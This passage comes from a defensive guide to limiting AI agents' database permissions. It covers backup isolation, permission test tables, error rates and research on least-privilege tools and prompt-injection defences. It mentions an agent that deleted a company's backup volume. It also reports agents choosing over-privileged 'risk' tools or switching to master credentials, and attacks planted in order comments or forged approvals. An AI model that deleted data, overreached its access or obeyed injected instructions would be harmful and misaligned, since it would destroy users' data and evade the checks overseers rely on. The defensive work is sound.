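PocketOS's ordinary backups failed because they were on the volume that the agent deleted. The company keeps its backups in a separate account with a different storage provider. The nightly job's credential can add backups but can't change or remove them, and the provider won't delete any backup until it is 90 days old. If an agent got hold of that credential, it could fill the storage with useless files, but the existing backups would survive.

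The rule that denies `backup.purge` to every agent remains, but under this arrangement the provider also stops it from deleting backups less than 90 days old, even if someone removes the rule or an agent finds a way around it. A live copy of the database on a second server wouldn't provide this protection, because it would repeat each deletion within seconds.

To protect orders placed since the last nightly backup, the company also has PostgreSQL save a continuous record of changes, so staff can restore the database to just before a mistake. The company sends this record to the backup account every few minutes, so it could lose only a few minutes of orders.

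Staff also need to know where the backups are and who can restore them. PocketOS's data existed the whole time, but its founder couldn't find that out for more than a day. The company keeps the restore instructions outside the systems they cover, with the names of two people who can use them. Only those two people's accounts can read the backups, because each backup contains the full customer list.

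## Testing the rules and measuring what they prevent

A small mistake in a rule can let an agent drop a table, so the company tests its rules before relying on them. It sends sample calls to the enforcement point and compares each decision with the one it expected. It runs the tests against a copy of the database, so a call that gets through by mistake does no harm.

### The test table

The company tests three roles: data analysts; order-desk agents, which correct and delete orders; and maintenance agents, which may ask to drop or empty tables. Its minimum scores define four trust tiers: 300–399, 400–699, 700–899, and 900 or more. With twelve tools, there are 3 × 4 × 12 = 144 cells, one for each combination of role, tier, and tool.

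Each group of four symbols below gives the expected decisions at scores of 350, 550, 750 and 950, in that order. "A" means allow, "P" means a person must approve, and a dash means deny.

| Tool | Data analyst | Order desk | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| `db.describe_schema` | A A A A | A A A A | A A A A |
| `db.query` | – A A A | – A A A | – – – – |
| `db.list_deleted_rows` | – A A A | – A A A | – – – – |
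| `report.write` | – A A A | – – – – | – – – – |
| `db.export_csv` | – – P P | – – – – | – – – – |
| `message.send` | – – P P | – – – – | – – – – |
| `db.update_rows` | – – – – | – – A A | – – – – |
| `db.delete_rows` | – – – – | – – A A | – – – – |
| `db.drop_table` | – – – – | – – – – | – – – P |
| `db.truncate_table` | – – – – | – – – – | – – – P |
| `backup.purge` | – – – – | – – – – | – – – – |
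| `sql.execute` | – – – – | – – – – | – – – – |

The test calls use arguments that the rules permit, such as a report saved in the analysts' own folder. The order-desk agents have already made their 30 supervised calls.

Someone who didn't write the rules should fill in the table of expected decisions, using the job descriptions and tool ratings. If that person copied the rules' output instead, the table would agree with the rules even where the rules were wrong.

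Of the table's 144 cells, 107 should be denials, 6 approvals and 31 allowed calls. A broken enforcement point that refused every call would still get 74% of the cells right, so the company looks at which cells fail rather than the percentage that pass.

One run per cell is enough because the evaluator always returns the same verdict for the same input. Argument conditions need their own tests. For example, an export of 5,000 rows should wait for approval, and the enforcement point should refuse one of 5,001. A few test calls also go through to the database, such as `SELECT cancel_order(1042)`, which the enforcement point should allow and the database should reject. After each test of a destructive tool, a script checks that the data is still there, in case the call ran despite the refusal.

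### Thresholds and faults

For each tool that a role may use, the company tests the minimum score the tool requires and a score just below it. There are 14 such pairs of role and tool, which makes 28 tests. These tests catch mistakes at the edge of a tier that scores from the middle would miss. If someone wrote "more than 700" instead of "at least 700", an agent at 750 would still get the right verdict, but an agent at 700 would get the wrong one.

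Trust scores can include fractions, so tests just below 700 use 699.9. This value also exposes software that rounds the score before comparing it. Four more tests check that an order-desk agent needs approval to update or delete rows after 29 supervised calls, but not after 30.

The next tests break something on purpose:

| Fault | How the tester causes it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown tool | Adds `db.merge_customers` to the server without a rule or rating | Deny for every role |
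| Renamed tool | Makes the server offer `db.drop_table` as `db.tidy_up` | Deny, even for a maintenance agent at 950 |
| Missing policy file | Removes the file and restarts the enforcement point | Deny every call |
| Failed trust lookup | Disconnects the service that supplies scores | Deny every call |

The trust lookup test needs an agent whose real score is high, since the rules would deny many calls from a low-scoring agent anyway. The missing-file test needs one call the rules normally allow and one they normally deny. If only the first gets through, the enforcement point is probably using an old copy of the rules. If both get through, it allows everything when it has no policy.

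Tests can also preserve a questionable default. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source checker for agents' commands, file operations and web requests, with 13 tests of its safety guarantees. The checker sends an action to a person for review if it hits an internal error, but it allows any action that matches no rule or risk pattern. Five of the tests confirm this default using harmless commands such as `git status`. A company that wanted to deny unmatched actions by default would have to change the setting and rewrite those tests.

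### Counting the two kinds of error

A verdict can be too loose or too strict, and the company counts the two separately:

wrongly allowed rate = verdicts looser than expected ÷ calls that should get "deny" or "ask"

wrongly blocked rate = verdicts stricter than expected ÷ calls that should get "allow" or "ask"

In the test table, the first rate is out of 113 cells and the second is out of 37.

Each rate also needs to be broken down by damage level. Suppose the company tests 1,000 calls that the rules should refuse, of which 990 try to save a report in the wrong folder and 10 try to drop a table. The wrongly allowed rate is 1% whether the rules allow 10 of the report calls or all 10 of the table deletions, but the second result is a 100% failure on critical tools. The company also breaks the rates down by confidentiality level, because `db.export_csv` rates low for damage but can expose confidential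 data.

The acceptable rate of wrongly blocked calls also varies by level. Refusing a legitimate table deletion delays one job, but refusing ordinary queries stops the analyst agent from doing anything useful.

Yang's results show how much an overall figure can leave out. They cover 300 actions, of which Yang had labelled 133 as safe, 38 as deserving a warning and 129 as dangerous.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions flagged |
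|---|---|---|---|
| 50 forbidden text patterns | 49.3% | 88.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, a language model, as judge | 82.3% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| AgentTrust's rules | 95.0% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| AgentTrust's rules plus DeepSeek-V3 | 88.0% | 0.8% | 9.0% |

Adding the model to the rules lowered overall accuracy by seven points, but it cut the number of missed dangerous actions from seven to one. That is a good trade for tools that can destroy data, but it may not be for routine work, because the combination flagged about four times as many safe actions.

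Yang wrote the rules, the scenarios and the labels, so these figures probably overstate how well the rules work. A second set of 630 scenarios was meant to be more independent, but Yang added rules for cases the software missed and then tested the software on the same scenarios. The 95.4% accuracy in that comparison therefore shows only how well the rules cover known cases. DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, and a current model might be a better judge.

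There is no standard set of measures for comparing such systems. Surapani and colleagues recommend reporting false denials, the burden on users and the added delay alongside the share of attacks stopped.

### Keeping permissions up to date

The company reruns the tests after any change to a server's tool list, the rules, the permission software or the database accounts. Each new tool adds 12 cells to the table.

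The company also removes permissions that agents don't use. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authority that an agent never needed from authority that it needed once and still holds. The company can use its logs to find both. If no analyst agent has called `db.list_deleted_rows` for 90 days, the company removes it from the analyst role, unless someone needs it for a rare job such as the annual accounts. If an agent got a temporary role to delete 40 duplicate orders, it should lose that role as soon as it finishes, even if the time limit hasn't run out.

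An agent can have more permissions than its tools could ever use. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for outside services with those their tools needed, and found six cases where they requested too many. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permissions for 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete emails, although its interface advertised only reading. A company can make the same comparison for its own agents without waiting for months of logs.

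Repeated denials need investigating because a rule may be too strict, an agent may be retrying a call that can never succeed, or an attacker may be steering the agent. The company reviews denied reads once a week, but it investigates the same day if an analyst agent tries to drop a table.

Each month, someone checks a random sample of permitted calls, because staff complaints won't reveal calls that were wrongly allowed. The sample includes extra calls from tools rated high or critical.

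A log of permitted calls doesn't show what each call did. The enforcement point may record that it allowed `db.delete_rows` at 10:42, but the server might have deleted 40 rows, 4,000 rows, or none because it lost its connection. The company gives each call an ID, and the database server records the outcome under that ID, including the number of rows changed. Comparing the two logs also reveals changes that bypassed the enforcement point, since they appear only in the database's log.

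Even a complete log can overstate what an agent needs. If an agent exports a whole table when a query would have answered the question, the log records that it used the export permission, even though it didn't need to. Several experiments have measured how often agents choose a more powerful tool than the task requires.

### Telling agents how powerful each tool is

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with three standard tools and three "risk" tools that have broader access, change more data or bypass safeguards. Any of the six can complete the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that 6 of 11 agents chose a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of the tasks.

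Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose better when they know how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, they ran all 544 tasks on eight models. In some runs, they added a label to each tool's description with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In others, they instructed the model to use the least privilege necessary, or gave it both the labels and the instruction. As a control, they added a label with the tool's typical response time, which is unrelated to privilege.

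The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, and a second call to the same tool worked. The risk tools always worked. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which showed the largest gain in tasks finished without a risk tool:

| What the model received | Used a risk tool before trying every standard tool | Used a risk tool at any point | Finished without a risk tool |
|---|---|---|---|
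| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the use of a risk tool. In one task, the model had to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, it tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a risk tool. With labels, it tried all three standard tools once before switching to the same risk tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, and the retry worked.

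The pattern varied between models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished more tasks without using a risk tool when given the instruction alone than when given the combination. Claude rarely used a risk tool under any condition, but with nothing extra it finished only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually reported the errors and stopped. The study counts this as a failure, though many companies would prefer an agent that stops to one that switches to master credentials.

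The labels in the main test separated standard tools from risk tools perfectly, which real labels may not do. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the labels with random numbers, two small models kept most of the improvement. That is encouraging, but it also means a model may follow a wrong label. The labels should therefore come from the company's own ratings.

All eight models are behind the current best, and the researchers used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to draft the labels. Better models may need less help choosing tools, but labels and an instruction take little effort to add, and the enforcement point still limits what a bad choice can do. A label might, for example, lead an analyst agent to retry a failed query before it asks to export the table.

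### Hiding risky tools until a task needs them

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes software that decides at every step which tools to show an agent, so that the agent can't choose the others. Each tool has a list of facts that must be true before it can run and a list of facts that it makes true. A risky tool also needs an authorization, such as a confirmed recipient for an email.

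The software looks for the cheapest route to the user's goal:

cost of a route = number of steps + λ × total risk of its tools

Low-risk tools add 0 to the total risk, medium-risk tools add 1, and high-risk tools add 4. The company running the agent chooses λ, which sets how strongly the software avoids risk. The software then shows only the next tool on the route, unless that tool is risky and the authorization is missing.

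The main test used 182 simulated tasks and a simple program in place of a model. The program always followed an injected instruction if the tool named in the instruction was visible to the program. Iyer and Babu added attacks in three wordings to 80 of the tasks, which gave 240 trials for each method.

| Method | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Show all 100 tools | 100% | 100% |
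| Show tools that could run now | 100% | 75% |
| Show the next useful tool, ignoring risk | 100% | 25% |
| Also check risk and authorization, λ = 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Also check risk and authorization, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0% |

The last row shows how over-blocking can make tasks fail. Suppose an agent could reach the goal with one high-risk step or four low-risk steps. At λ = 0.5 the shortcut scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the safer route scores 4, so the software picks the shortcut for its lower score. It then hides the risky tool because the authorization is missing, and the agent gets stuck. At λ = 2 the shortcut scores 9, so the software picks the safer route. With the lower setting, half of the tasks that required an authorized action failed.

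With seven real models, as with the simple program, 25% of attacks succeeded when the software ignored risk and none did when it checked authorization. This agreement is limited evidence because both rates follow from the experiment's design. The 25% reflects the 20 tasks out of 80 that included a risky shortcut, and the 0% follows from hiding the tool, as it did in Uppala's experiment.

The protection also depends on who can supply the authorization. When the injected text could forge it, the attack success rate went back up to 25%. The benchmark's approval rule is also loose, because reading a file can supply the approval to delete it. Iyer and Babu specify that such approvals must come from verified data or the user, not from the file's text. Even so, the company would want a separate approval step for anything as serious as dropping a table.

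### Rules that follow the data

SEAgent, the system Ji and colleagues built around the five labels described earlier, uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy governs what every program may do and the programs can't change it. SEAgent records information flows in a graph and checks each new call against that graph. Once unfiltered information from an outside source has reached the agent, one rule blocks any tool that writes or executes and has moderate or high sensitivity.

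On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps applications separate, let 0.8% of attacks through. But SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches. If the company labelled its own database as a local source, this rule wouldn't apply to a hostile customer comment stored there.

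Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 tasks. SEAgent wrongly flagged two of them as attacks. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. That rate is low, but it doesn't show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the same rules would have blocked. Many office tasks consist of reading a message from someone outside and acting on it, which is what the rule forbids.

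SEAgent also clears the agent's memory after each request and restores only what seems relevant. With this feature on, accuracy on API-Bank tasks that used two tools was 50.0%, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected agent. Across all tasks, the drop was smaller, from 73.0% to 68.3%.

### Rules written for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a new policy for each request. If the user asks for a summary of one email, the policy might allow only a search for that email. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, then checks whether each change permits any call that the old policy didn't. The software immediately applies changes that only narrow the policy, but any expansion needs approval.

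Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

In these tests, the software approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. However, real users might pay less attention than a researcher running a test.

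GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist these attacks better even without a defence. Against Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded with no defence and 0.5% with Progent. The relative improvement is still large, but GPT-4o's drop from 39.9% overstates what a company would gain today.

MiniScope also works out permissions for each task, but it uses a solver instead of a model to choose them. The agent submits a plan, and the solver finds the smallest set of permissions that covers every call in it. Zhu and colleagues compared this with asking a model to choose. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, found the smallest set for 70% to 83% of tasks, and two open models found it for 20% to 34%. The models' choices allowed up to 2.2 times as many operations as the solver's.

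The solver added only 1% to 6% to the running time, but it can't check whether the plan is good. If an injected instruction adds "delete all emails" to the plan, the solver will find the smallest set of permissions for that too, and the user has to refuse them. Zhu and colleagues simulated both the users and three months of their Gmail requests, and found that users would have to confirm between 18% and 60% of the requests, depending on how cautious they were.

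Sometimes there is also no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two permissions can each be enough for a task even though neither includes everything the other allows. A solver can still pick one by assigning each permission a weight, but the choice then depends on those weights. ToolPrivBench's reviewers discarded tasks where it was unclear which tool had more privilege, so its results apply to the easier choices.

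### Testing on the company's own work

Simulated tools make these experiments safe and repeatable, but researchers can undo any damage by resetting the simulation, so the experiments count harmful calls, not lost data. An unwanted email usually raises the attack success rate as much as an emptied orders table does. The researchers also chose the policies, and often the tasks, so their rules may fit the tests better than a company's rules will fit its work.

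The company can get more relevant figures by replaying a month of real requests on a copy of its database, once with the rules on and once with them off. Suppose that agents complete 470 of 500 requests without the rules and 455 with them. The rules then reduce the number of completed requests by 15, or 3% of all requests, and someone can review each one to decide whether a rule is too strict. Agents' results vary from run to run, so the company repeats the comparison before attributing a small difference to the rules.

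It then plants hostile instructions in the copied order comments and counts the wrongly allowed calls at each damage and confidentiality level. These trials cover only a sample of possible attacks, so even if none of 48 attempts to misuse a critical tool succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate of similar attempts is about 6%.

The company can also use the copy to test detection and recovery, which the simulations leave out. A tester deliberately lets one table deletion through, and an employee who wasn't warned has to notice it and restore the table. The company records how long this takes and how many orders are missing afterwards.
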